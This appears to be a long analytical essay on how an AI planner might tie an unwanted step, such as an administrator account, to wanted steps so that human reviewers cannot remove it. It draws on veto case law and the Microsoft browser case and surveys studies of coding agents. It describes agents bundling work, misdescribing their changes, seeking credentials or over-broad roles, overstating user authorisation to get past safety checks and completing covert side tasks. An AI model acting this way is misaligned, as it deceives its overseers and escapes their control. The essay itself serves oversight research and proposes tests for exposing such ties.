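This protection may weaken over several rounds. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) points out that an agenda setter who is unsure what voters want can learn from the proposals they reject and adjust the next one. A hospital that rejects a plan and explains exactly how much it objects to the account helps the planner judge how much harm the next version can include and still be accepted.

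### Misjudging the harm

A single reviewer is well protected against a tied step only if they have a fair idea of *h*, whereas to reject a separate step they only have to know that it is harmful. Suppose the account would do 150 of harm, because it would let the planner alter patients' records, but the hospital estimates the harm at 20. If the hospital can strike the account freely, this mistake doesn't matter, because it strikes any step it thinks is harmful. If the planner has tied the account to the switch, the hospital compares 100 − 20 with 0 and approves the plan. It ends up with −50, which is worse than keeping the old system.

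The hospital can also lose by overestimating the harm. If the harm from the account is 20 and the hospital estimates it at 120, it rejects the plan and loses a net benefit of 80. A rival plan reduces the losses from both mistakes. With *A* = 90, the hospital would choose the rival in either case, and would be misled into approving the dangerous account only if it estimated the harm at 10 or less.

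In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) studied voters who know the status quo but can't see exactly what a proposal contains. The agenda setter then has no reason to compromise, because voters can't see a compromise and reward it. The setter does best by proposing exactly what it wants, and voters may choose something worse than the status quo.

Lupia also ran laboratory elections to test how much information helps voters. The option that fully informed voters would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections when voters had no information and 37 of 40 when they had full information. In another version, voters learned only that the setter had paid to put the proposal to a vote. They could infer that the proposal was a big enough change to be worth paying for, and that option won 69 of 80 elections. An AI planner can add a step to a plan with almost no effort,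 so the hospital would learn much less from the planner's decision to add one.

A trustworthy endorsement is another source of information that takes little effort to use. In Lupia's model, voters make better choices when a reliable source tells them which side of the status quo a proposal is on, even if it tells them nothing else. When Lupia surveyed Californians who had just voted on insurance reform in 1988, those who knew where the main interest groups stood, but not the details of the measures, voted much like similar people who knew the details. The hospital could ask a security specialist how much damage a permanent administrator account might do. Unlike the endorser in the model, the specialist could be wrong, but even a rough estimate would help if it showed that the harm was closer to 150 than to 20.

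## Who has done this before, and how did courts respond?

Legislators have often tied provisions together so that a governor could not remove one and keep the rest. Microsoft did something similar in the 1990s when it mixed its web browser into Windows. Judges had to decide which of these ties were legitimate and what to do about the others. People created all of these ties without AI.

### Vetoing part of a bill

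In this comparison, the legislature is the planner, the bill is the plan and the governor is the reviewer. The US president can only sign or veto a whole bill, but most state governors can also veto individual items in spending bills. Justice Harris put the number of such governors at 43 in *Welden v. Ray*, a 1975 Iowa case. An item is usually a sum of money for a specific purpose. Legislators can override the veto, typically with a two-thirds vote.

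This power is meant to restrain spending. It is also meant to separate issues so that each has to succeed on its merits, as the Washington Supreme Court explained in *Washington State Legislature v. Lowry*. That works against logrolling, in which legislators combine measures that would fail alone, like the losing issues in the bundles that Jones and colleagues studied.

Legislators can abuse the arrangement by attaching an unpopular rule to money the state needs, and a governor can abuse it by striking words until the remainder means something the legislature never voted for. Courts have tried to prevent both, but a rule that stops one often makes the other easier.

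### Provisions that do not belong

In 1976, Louisiana Governor Edwin Edwards signed the state's yearly spending bill but vetoed twelve of its provisions. He argued that they were ordinary laws that legislators had put in the wrong kind of bill. The state constitution allowed the governor to veto any "line item", but these provisions mostly set rules rather than granting money.

In *Henry v. Edwards*, Justice Marcus (1977) wrote that legislators may attach conditions to the money they grant, and that a governor who dislikes a proper condition has to veto the money as well. Otherwise the governor could spend the money on terms the legislature never approved. But legislators may not hide general laws in a spending bill, because the governor would have to accept them or veto money the government needs to operate.

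To tell the two apart, the court asked whether a provision had enough "connexity", or connection, with an item of spending to belong logically in a budget. It was not enough that the provision concerned the agency receiving the money, or that legislators had worded it as a condition. The results show how the test worked:

| Provision | Did the veto stand? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition to meet before an agency receives funds | No | It controls the spending itself |
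| A formula for distributing funds | No | It is a budget matter |
| Legislative review of spending and prisoner transfers | Yes | Legislators could pass it as a separate law |
| Safety standards for equipment the state buys | Yes | It sets safety policy, although it reads like a condition |
| A rule giving campus parking revenue a permanent use | Yes | It is not a grant of money for a particular year |

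The court upheld nine vetoes and struck down two. It upheld the twelfth only in part, because the vetoed provision combined a proper instruction to spend money lawfully with the parking rule and an attempt to discourage people from advocating the overthrow of the government.

The remedy was to treat each misplaced provision as a separate item, so the governor could strike it and keep the funding. For the hospital, this would be like giving the administrator account its own step number, no matter which step the planner had put it in.

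Justice Dennis agreed that governors must not strike proper conditions but objected to letting them strike misplaced provisions. The court had itself defined an item as a sum of money, and none of those provisions contained one. Dennis thought the judges should have declared the provisions unconstitutional themselves. An outside judge would then decide whether a provision belonged and the governor would gain no new power, whereas the majority let the governor act first, though a court might correct the governor later.

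The majority's test is also vague. Marcus admitted the line could look hard to draw and concluded that the final test was "appropriateness". That may help decide whether a parking rule belongs in a state budget, but two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether an account set-up belongs in a database installation.

### 103 repeals in one section

In Washington State, the governor may veto single items in spending bills, but in any other bill can veto no less than a whole section. Voters added this limit in 1974, after governors had begun striking single clauses. The limit let legislators protect a provision simply by putting it in the same section as something the governor wanted.

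The state's Supreme Court changed its mind about this tactic twice. In *Fain v. Chapman* (1980), legislators had put several subjects in one section. The court let the governor veto part of it, holding that courts decide what counts as a section. In *Motorcycle Dealers* (1988), the court overruled *Fain* and held that a section is whatever the legislature labels as one.

The 1988 rule was simple to apply but also easy to exploit. In 1994 legislators passed a bill in which one section contained 103 numbered subsections, each repealing an entire law or section of a law. Governor Mike Lowry vetoed two of the subsections, but the 1988 rule would have required him to accept or reject all 103 together.

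In 1997 the Washington Supreme Court upheld Lowry's vetoes. The court said it would still normally accept the legislature's labels, but not when legislators had obviously arranged a bill to get around the veto. The unnatural arrangement was easy to see here because each subsection repealed what had been one or more whole sections.

The majority refused to define such manipulation precisely, because a definition would be "more likely to provide guidelines for evasion". A hospital that published an exact rule for acceptable ties would have the same problem, since a planner could write its ties to satisfy the rule. But people who draft honestly also need to know what is allowed. The dissent called the new approach unworkable and wanted to keep the 1988 rule. A third opinion supported the new approach but said the majority had overruled *Motorcycle Dealers* and should admit it.

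The case also involved conditions on spending. One bill gave the state patrol $145,609,000 for field operations and restricted which officers could have patrol cars. The majority pointed out that a governor was unlikely to veto the whole sum over a disagreement about cars, even if the rule was foolish. The majority therefore let the governor strike the rule and keep the money. The Louisiana court would not have allowed this for a proper condition.

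Two years later, in a case about Governor Gary Locke, the judges considered a provision on what poor families pay towards childcare. Legislators had passed it twice, and it had been vetoed twice, before they placed it inside a larger part of a budget. As Justice Gordon McCloud (2021) recounts in *Washington State Legislature v. Inslee*, that history was suspicious enough for the court to stop trusting the legislature's labels. But Locke had struck a payment schedule and left the sentence requiring the payments. The two belonged together, so the veto was invalid despite the provision's suspicious history.

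Gordon McCloud's own case began in 2019, when Governor Jay Inslee struck one sentence from seven grant programmes. The sentence barred officials from considering a vehicle's fuel type when awarding transport grants. According to KNKX's *Gov. Jay Inslee overstepped veto authority, state Supreme Court rules*, legislators wanted to protect transit agencies that could not switch to zero-emission vehicles straight away.

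The court ruled seven to two against Inslee. It examined the bill's format, history and practical effect, and found no clear attempt to evade the veto. Legislators had used their usual format, the sentence had never been vetoed before, and it directly governed how officials spent the money. Inslee could have vetoed each grant together with its sentence.

Inslee argued that legislators could have put the sentence in a separate subsection. Gordon McCloud replied that "there is always another way to structure any given bill", so the fact that an alternative existed proved little. This is a much harder standard for the reviewer than asking whether a comparable plan avoids the tie. The court had a constitutional reason for this standard, because the legislature controls public spending and judges are reluctant to redraft its bills. The court also looked for manipulation in the bill and its history,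 without requiring proof that individual legislators acted in bad faith.

### A clause that tied climate laws to transport

A second dispute with Inslee was already under way. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a clean fuel standard to reduce the carbon intensity of transport fuels. One clause delayed parts of the law until legislators passed a transport funding package with a fuel tax increase. A companion law on carbon emissions had a similar clause.

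Governor Inslee wanted the climate laws without the delay, so he vetoed the delay clause in the fuel law even though it was only part of a section. Northwest News Network's *Once again, Washington lawmakers sue Inslee over vetoes* (2021) reports his argument that legislators' only possible reason for putting a delay affecting several sections inside a single section was to protect it from a veto.

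In the emissions law, Inslee struck the whole section containing the clause. This was plainly within the governor's power, while striking only the clause might have been illegal. But the section also contained obligations for companies that emit greenhouse gases, which Inslee said other sections already covered. The law firm DWT judged in *Legislature v. Inslee… Again* (2021) that the law could probably work without the section, but saw some risk that losing it would cause trouble.

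Legislators defended the link as an honest bargain. Moderate Democrats in the state senate had supported the fuel law because of it. Senator Mark Mullet, quoted in Washington State Wire's *Tensions swirl as Inslee issues partial vetoes of “Grand Bargain” provisions*, asked why legislators should vote for a bill that addresses their concerns if the governor can then remove the part that addresses them. The governor's office replied that Inslee had never been party to a bargain. The fuel law's main sponsor, Representative Joe Fitzgibbon, also disliked the link and thought it might break the constitutional rule that a bill must have a single subject.

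Mullet's defence is good. People who don't trust each other to keep a promise can tie two measures together so that neither side takes its half of a deal and drops the other half. The clean fuel standard did not need a fuel tax to work, and the clause was there to keep the two together, so it fits the definition of manufactured coupling. Yet its supporters were open about its purpose. The hospital's finance department could similarly agree to the new system only if another department cut its costs. A planner could reasonably include that condition if it said who had asked for it.

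The dispute ended without a ruling on the clause, as far as the public record shows. The legislature sued in December 2021 to challenge the fuel law veto and new vetoes of the sentence about fuel type. The Herald's *Lawmakers’ latest legal fight with Inslee nears a quiet end* reports that Inslee conceded the vetoes about fuel type, citing the court's November decision. In 2022 legislators passed a transport package without a fuel tax increase and deleted the linking clause from the fuel law. Leaders on both sides then said there was little left to argue about. The Washington Court of Appeals (2025) confirmed the deletion in a case about the package, a 16-year plan worth $17 billion.

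### When the remainder is something nobody proposed

A reviewer who can strike any step may also do harm. If the hospital deletes "check the copy" but keeps "switch patients over", staff will move patients to records nobody has checked. The shortened plan still runs, but the planner never proposed it and the hospital may not have meant to choose it.

Iowa's courts have dealt with this problem in spending bills. In one bill, legislators granted $500,000 a year to treat alcoholism and barred any local unit from receiving more than 15% of it. Governor Robert Ray struck the 15% limit and left the funding in place. He also struck limits on how many people certain agencies could employ.

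Justice Uhlenhopp (1975), writing for the majority in *Welden v. Ray*, held that Ray could not veto the conditions on the money without also vetoing the money. He quoted an Arizona court's example in which legislators fund half of a university dormitory on condition that donors pay for the other half. If the governor strikes the condition, the state has made an unconditional grant that the legislators might have firmly opposed.

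The case drew on a 1971 decision in which Iowa's court had let a governor strike a rule against moving highway engineers' offices. In dissent, Harris summarised that decision as requiring the struck part to be a complete idea that could stand alone as legislation, and the remainder to be complete and workable, with no "scar tissue". Justice Schultz (1985), in *Rush v. Ray*, traces the scar tissue image to a Virginia case, in which the judges described an item as something a governor can remove whole from a bill without cutting into the text around it.

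For the Iowa majority, it was not enough that what remained would work. The alcoholism programme could have run without the 15% limit, but legislators had not agreed to fund it that way. So after striking a step, a reviewer has to check both whether the rest of the plan works and whether someone would still choose it.

Harris mainly objected that the majority had given legislators an easy way to protect anything they liked from veto. In the 1971 case, the judges had said that the rule about offices would probably have been safe if legislators had worded it as a ban on spending the bill's money on the move. The practical effect could be much the same, but a few extra words would turn a separate rule into a condition on spending. The majority did recognise one kind of evasion. Legislators who grant a lump sum and then divide it among named purposes cannot claim that the governor must accept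 or veto the whole sum.

In *Rush*, the majority and the dissent applied the same test but reached opposite conclusions. Governor Ray had struck clauses that barred officials from transferring money granted in five bills to other uses. Schultz and the majority found scar tissue, because the money could now go to purposes the legislators had not approved. Harris, dissenting again, found none, because each department would still use its money as planned and the clauses mattered only if money was left over.

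Wisconsin gives its governor much more freedom. The governor may approve a spending bill "in part", and courts have allowed vetoes of single words and digits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Risser v. Klauser* lists the main limits. For example, what remains after a veto must be a "complete, entire, and workable law" and must relate to the original bill. Voters have also barred governors from striking letters to make new words and from joining parts of different sentences to make a new one.

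In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature passed a budget that let school districts raise an extra $325 per pupil in each of the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years. Governor Tony Evers deleted words, digits and a dash so that the dates read "2023–2425", which extended the increase from two years to 402. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to hold a vote.

Justice Karofsky (2025) upheld the veto in *Lemieux v. Evers*, writing for a four-to-three majority. The challengers argued that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. Karofsky replied that the court had read "part" to mean "less than" the original only when a governor wrote in a smaller sum of money, and Evers had only deleted text. The challengers also argued that the ban on making new words from letters should cover making new numbers from digits, but Karofsky read the ban literally. She concluded that the remaining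 text was workable and still concerned school funding, and that it did not matter how much the policy had changed.

A law that the legislature had never voted for therefore satisfied the workable-remainder rule. Checking that the remaining steps of an AI plan still run would have the same weakness, so the hospital should also read the shortened plan as if it were new.

Karofsky wrote that legislators could respond by changing the increase in a later budget, putting policies in bills that the governor cannot veto in part, or anticipating the veto when drafting. The last two invite more defensive drafting, which shows that a reviewer who strikes steps too freely gives even an honest planner a reason to tie them together.

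Legislators also proposed a constitutional amendment to stop governors from using partial vetoes to create or increase taxes or fees. It went to voters on 3 November 2026, and news reports the next day conflicted on the result. Goldstein (2026), in *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*, reported that it passed, while Fox 96.9, in *Wisconsin votes ‘No’ on 2/3 State Referendums* (2026), reported that "No" received 50.7% of the vote.

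### Microsoft and Internet Explorer

A bill is only text, so a court can split two provisions by declaring them separate. The Microsoft case concerned ties inside working software, which are more like the hospital's locked database.

In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft, whose Windows ran on most personal computers, saw Navigator as a threat because programmers might start writing software for the browser instead of for Windows. Microsoft included its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and did not let computer makers remove it. The computer makers were in the same position as the reviewer. They could hardly sell computers without Windows, so they accepted Internet Explorer as well.

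In December 1997 a federal judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to stop requiring manufacturers to take Internet Explorer with Windows 95. Microsoft answered that Windows would not work without the browser's files. It offered manufacturers an outdated version of Windows or one that would not start properly. Jackson then had someone remove Internet Explorer with the ordinary uninstall tool. The removal took less than 90 seconds, and Windows still worked.

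The two sides meant different things by "remove". The uninstall tool took away the user's access to the browser but left many shared files in place, whereas Microsoft's broken version also lacked those files. An appeals court overturned Jackson's order in 1998, partly because it did not want judges to redesign software.

By then the US government and a group of states had brought a larger antitrust case. In his 1999 findings, Jackson concluded that Microsoft had placed browsing code in the same files as code that Windows needed for other tasks, so deleting those files to remove the browser would damage Windows. He also had evidence of motive, because a Microsoft manager had written in 1995 that binding the browser to Windows would make using another browser "a jolting experience".

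Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who testified for the government, wrote a program to test the claim that Windows and Internet Explorer were inseparable. It removed the ways to start and use Internet Explorer from Windows 98 but left the shared code that other features needed. Jackson found that the rest of Windows still worked. Microsoft objected that Felten had merely hidden the browser, since most of its code was still there.

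In February 1999 Microsoft played a video in court that was meant to show that Felten's program slowed Windows down. David Boies, the government's lawyer, noticed that a window's title looked wrong for a computer that had run the program. Jim Allchin, the Microsoft executive presenting the video, conceded that there was a problem with the demonstration. The video also combined footage from more than one computer. Microsoft recorded a new demonstration with government observers present. The mistakes showed why the party that made a tie should not be the only one to test it, though they didn't prove that the browser was separable.

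The appeals court's 2001 opinion in *United States v. Microsoft* looked separately at three design choices:

- Microsoft had left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs. The court found this unlawful, because it discouraged manufacturers from installing a rival browser and Microsoft had not justified it.
- Microsoft had mixed browser and system code in the same files. The court found this unlawful for the same reasons. Microsoft denied the mixing and said that the very same code did both jobs, but the judges let Jackson's finding stand because the testimony conflicted.
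- Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another browser. The court accepted this, because Microsoft explained that some features, such as online help, needed functions that Navigator did not have.

The outcome depended on whether Microsoft could give a specific reason for each choice, and general claims about the benefits of integration were not enough. The court did not rule that all such bundling was illegal. It sent back to the lower court a separate claim about tying the two products, so that the benefits and harms could be weighed more fully, and the government then dropped it.

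Microsoft made its best defence in 2002, when a new judge considered remedies. Several states wanted Microsoft to offer a version of Windows that let manufacturers remove the code for the browser and some other features. Stuart Madnick, an MIT professor, testified for Microsoft that the parts of an operating system depend on each other for good engineering reasons. Programmers reuse code to avoid writing and maintaining it several times. If many features call the same code, it may be unclear which code belongs to "the browser", and deleting it can break both Windows and other companies' programs.

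Madnick and Felten could both be largely right. Felten had shown that people could give up the browser and keep the rest of Windows, and Madnick was explaining why engineers could not safely delete everything the browser used. But Madnick's evidence does not show that Microsoft had to mix the code. Once other software relies on a dependency, removing it can be difficult even if there was never a good reason to create it.

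The final remedy followed this distinction. Microsoft had to let manufacturers and users hide Internet Explorer's icons and menu entries and choose another browser as the default, but it did not have to remove the code. An appeals court upheld the remedy in 2004. Hiding the browser dealt with much of the competitive harm, because manufacturers could offer a rival without confusing customers with two visible browsers.

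### What carries over to AI plans

The most useful lesson for a hospital is to ask the planner for a specific reason for each tie. Microsoft won where it could name a feature that needed Internet Explorer and lost where it could not name a benefit. The hospital would still have to test each reason.

Courts also learned a lot from the history behind each combination. The childcare provision looked suspicious because governors had already vetoed it twice, and Microsoft's internal messages showed why it wanted to bind the browser to Windows. A single AI plan has no such record, but the hospital could create one by keeping every draft and noting which steps it had rejected. If it removed the administrator account from one draft and the next draft included the account in the database installation, that would be a reason to examine the plan more closely.

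The legal remedies carry over less well. Treating the account as a separate item works if the dependency exists only because the planner declared it, but a locked database still has to be redesigned. Hiding the account would be worse than useless, because the planner could still use it.

A hospital can also defer much less to an AI planner than a court does to a legislature. Judges accept most of a legislature's drafting choices because voters elected it to make them. An AI planner has no such mandate, so the hospital can ask for a version of the plan without the tie. It can ask before any work starts, whereas the Washington court took more than two years to rule on one sentence about fuel.

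## Do AI systems already produce plans like this?

AI systems sometimes bundle unrelated work together and sometimes describe their work incorrectly. Nobody appears to have shown that they do either to stop a reviewer from removing part of the work.

The evidence comes from measurements of real AI systems, nearly all of them coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. Researchers can study these agents because much of their work is public. An agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. A pull request contains finished work, unlike a plan, but the maintainer is in a similar position to the hospital because merging normally accepts the whole request. A maintainer who wants only part of it has to edit the code or ask for a new version.

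### Bundled work

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers made in early 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 that the same developers had made without it. They labelled a sample of the merged requests by purpose. Of the 213 in the sample made with Claude Code, 85 (39.9%) had more than one purpose, compared with 27 of the 221 made without it (12.2%).

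Much of this bundling looks harmless. The most common pairing was a new feature with tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. Maintainers usually want the two together. The labels also don't show who chose the combination, and a developer may have asked Claude Code for both parts.

A change can also have several purposes without its parts depending on each other. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and also corrects some spelling in the manual. A maintainer can drop the spelling corrections and keep the fix. If the agent instead renames a function and writes the fix to use the new name, it has created a dependency, and the maintainer can't drop the renaming without breaking the fix.

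A narrower comparison found less bundling by agents than by people. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrequested refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) in 3,691 agent-written solutions to 128 programming tasks, none of which was mainly about refactoring. They found it in 21.43% of the agents' solutions and 36.72% of human solutions to the same tasks. But in a separate example from a real project, an agent asked to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

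Larger pull requests from AI coding agents tend to be merged less often than small ones, which is some reason to doubt that bundling helps get unwanted code accepted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, of which maintainers had merged 71%. The unmerged ones tended to change more lines and more files, though only modestly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a later analysis by Destefanis and colleagues that found the same pattern for every agent they studied. But size is a crude proxy for coupling, since a single line can tie two changes together.

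Maintainers rarely say that they rejected a pull request for being too big. Watanabe and colleagues list size among the leading reasons, but it accounts for only 3 of the 92 rejections they examined, and in 59 cases nobody gave a reason. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests and found 24 with unwanted features, including one where a reviewer asked for "smaller granular PRs", while 228 had received no meaningful human attention. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, identified 14 reasons for rejecting agents' bug fixes, and bundling was not one of them. They found no clear reason for about half of the 306 rejections in their sample.

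Looking at rejected requests also misses successful coupling, because a maintainer who accepts an unwanted change to get the rest merges the request. To find such cases, researchers would have to ask maintainers which parts of a merged request they would have left out if they could.

### Inaccurate descriptions

A declared-only dependency is a false statement about a plan, so it matters how often agents misdescribe their own work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the code and found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

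Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 requests with partial or serious mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Many of these may be unfinished jobs, since the researchers advise reviewers to check that the request contains any changes at all and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes. These omissions are closer to the hospital's problem, because a reviewer who relies on the description cannot object to an administrator account it doesn't mention.

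Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had almost none of those requests accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%. Inaccurate descriptions therefore don't seem to help agents get their work accepted, though this is only a correlation.

The 1.7% is a rough estimate from a formula that checks, for example, whether a description mentions tests when no test files have changed. When the researchers compared the formula with human judgements, about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not seriously mismatched, and it missed nearly half of the seriously mismatched ones. It also doesn't check claims about dependencies, so it wouldn't catch a description that lists every change correctly but falsely says that one of them needs another.

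### Steps that nobody asked for

Developers of AI agents have many examples of agents taking actions no one requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. One agent ran into a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. Anthropic distinguishes this from a model pursuing its own goal, which it says it does not currently see in practice.

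One incident in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) closely resembles the hospital example. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That one step would have granted the access the user wanted along with far more power than they had asked for, but an automated check blocked it. Nothing in the description of the incident suggests that Claude chose the role because it would be hard to refuse. A broad ready-made role may have been the easiest way to do the job.

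False claims about permission also occur, though rarely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes cases in which the model got around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored internally. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, and found no long-term strategic deception. But the card also reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring.

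OpenAI reports progress on a similar problem, keeping models within the scope that users have authorised. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does this better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Some unrequested actions may happen simply because a model has forgotten its instructions. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI says that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

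No published test appears to check whether a model ties an unwanted step to a wanted one. Anthropic's card lists evaluations of misuse, misleading users and covert side tasks, but none of how a model connects the steps of a plan. Unlike a covert side task, which works only if nobody notices it, a tied step can be in full view.

### What users approve and how closely they read

Current tools differ in what they ask people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the main designs and reports that some agents, including Devin, present a plan for approval, while most products ask about individual commands, often showing only a line of raw code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer.

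The same paper argues that users need a clearer way to refuse. "Do not read my password file" rules out one action, while "do not do anything that needs my password" rules out every way of getting the same result. Similarly, a hospital that strikes step 5 might be rejecting only that step, or might be forbidding the planner from ever having administrator access. If the hospital doesn't say which, the planner could put the administrator account into another step without breaking any instruction.

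Reviewing actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Each action passes its own check, but together they send information the user had prohibited.

People seem to examine plans more critically than commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test how well people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

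The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automated check. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the prompt did not clearly show what the command would do.

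None of these figures shows whether people check the dependencies in a plan. The 39% could include plans that misunderstood the task, cost too much or contained one bad step. A simple experiment would be to show half of a group the hospital plan as it stands and the other half the same plan with the false sentence "step 4 requires step 5" added. The difference in how many people strike the account would show how much the sentence protects it.

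Public records of how people review agents' work may become less complete. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers review changes in conversation with the agent. Such reviews leave no pull request comments for researchers to study. A reviewer can also ask the agent why a change is needed, but the explanation then comes from the system that wrote the change.

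### An experiment on strategic coupling

The most direct test would be to give a planner the same job under two rules and compare the plans. The instructions would be identical except that one version would let the hospital strike individual steps, while the other would require it to accept or reject the whole plan.

Researchers would first write and test a plan in which no wanted step depends on the account, to confirm that any such dependence is unnecessary. They would also require every plan to include the account, so that the planner chooses only how to connect it to the other steps. Otherwise, a planner whose plan will be approved or rejected as a whole might leave the account out, which would make the two sets of plans hard to compare.

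The planner would also need a reason to protect the account, so the instructions could specify that its later jobs will be judged on speed and will go faster with administrator access.

A difference between the two rules would not be enough by itself. A helpful planner that knows the hospital may strike steps should explain more dependencies, because the hospital now needs that information, and some of the extra explanations may be wrong. The experiment therefore needs a comparison step that the hospital is just as likely to strike but that the planner has no reason to protect, such as a printed newsletter about the move. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

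| Unnecessary ties per 100 plans | Hospital can strike single steps | Hospital must decide on the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| **To the account** | 30 | 10 |
| **To the newsletter** | 12 | 10 |

When the hospital can strike steps, the planner adds 20 more ties to the account but only 2 more to the newsletter. The difference of 18 would be evidence that the planner ties the account to other steps because the hospital could otherwise remove it. A planner that merely overestimates dependencies would tie both steps about equally often.

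Running each plan on dummy records without the account would then separate the declared-only ties from the built ones.

A positive result would be stronger evidence if the planner's motive did not come from its instructions. If the instructions told it to obtain the account by any means, the result would show only that the model can use this tactic. Researchers could repeat the test with weaker hints and finally with none. They could also train planners under each rule and see whether ties become more common even when no one gives the planner a reason to make them.

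The model's written reasoning might help to show intent, for instance if it mentioned that the hospital would otherwise strike the account. The absence of such a remark would be weaker evidence that the model had no such intent, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

A negative result would be informative only if it covered many plans. If 1,000 plans contained no suspicious ties, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Behaviour as rare as the overstated permissions in Anthropic's monitoring, which occurred in fewer than one response in 10,000, would probably not appear in a sample that size.

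## How can a claimed dependency be tested?

If the planner says that the switch needs the administrator account, the hospital can check the claim in three ways:

- **Deletion.** Does the plan still work without step 5?
- **Replanning.** Does any plan, however different, reach the wanted goals without step 5?
- **Costing.** How much worse is the best such plan?

The answers can differ. The table compares the false claim and the locked database with a third case, where the dependency is real because the new software accepts the switch only from the planner's account and the hospital can't change that.

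| Why step 4 seems to need step 5 | Deletion | Replanning | Costing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner falsely says so | The plan still works | Finds a plan without the account | No extra cost |
| Step 5 creates the database key | The plan breaks | Finds a plan in which the IT department creates the key | Whatever that change costs |
| The software accepts only the planner's account | The plan breaks | Finds no plan | There is nothing to price |

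Deletion exposes the declared-only dependency, but it can't tell the built one from the genuine one. Replanning can.

These tests come from automated planning and software engineering, where people use them to tidy up plans and code. The evidence consists of theory, measurements of planning programs and coding agents, and experiments with human users. Nobody appears to have tried the tests on dependencies that a planner added to influence a reviewer.

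### Deleting one step

Planning researchers call a step redundant if the plan still reaches its goals without it, and justified if the plan would fail without it. In a plan to make tea, for example, boiling the kettle is redundant if the water is already hot. Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang formalised the idea in 1992, and their *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993) is a short version with kitchen examples.

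The weakest check they describe follows causal links backwards from the goal and keeps every step that supplies something a later step uses. It is quick, but it easily passes unnecessary steps. If you pour hot water into a cup and then put the cup in a microwave, the microwave counts as justified because it is the last step that makes the water hot. Step 5 could pass in the same way if it came just before the switch and granted a permission that the IT staff already had, because it would then count as the step that supplied the permission.

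A better check is to remove each step in turn and see whether the rest still works. This catches the duplicate permission, because the staff keep their own when the account is removed. Felten applied much the same test to working software with a program for removing Internet Explorer.

Checking steps one at a time can miss steps that are useless as a group. Fink and Yang give the example of a plan to fill a cup with water, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. The plan works without the emptying and refilling, but removing only one of them breaks it, because a full cup can't be filled again and the microwave step needs a full cup.

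In the interleaved steps described earlier, one step locks staff out of the records, and a later step lets them back in and also creates the account. These steps could protect the account in this way even if nothing between them needed the lock. If the hospital deletes only the later step, staff stay locked out, so the switch fails and the account looks necessary.

### Removing steps in groups

Fink and Yang's greedy elimination procedure can find such groups:

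1. Remove one step.
2. Remove any steps that can no longer run, and repeat until all the remaining steps can.
3. If the remaining steps still reach the goals, leave the removed ones out. Otherwise, put them back and try another step.

Suppose the hospital first removes the step that locks staff out. The step that lets them back in can't run, because nothing is locked, so the hospital removes it too, along with the account. The rest of the plan still works.

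If the hospital starts with the step that creates the account, it gets the opposite answer, because staff stay locked out, the switch can't run, and the procedure puts everything back. So a reviewer who tests only the step they dislike may conclude that it is needed, when testing every step would have shown that it isn't.

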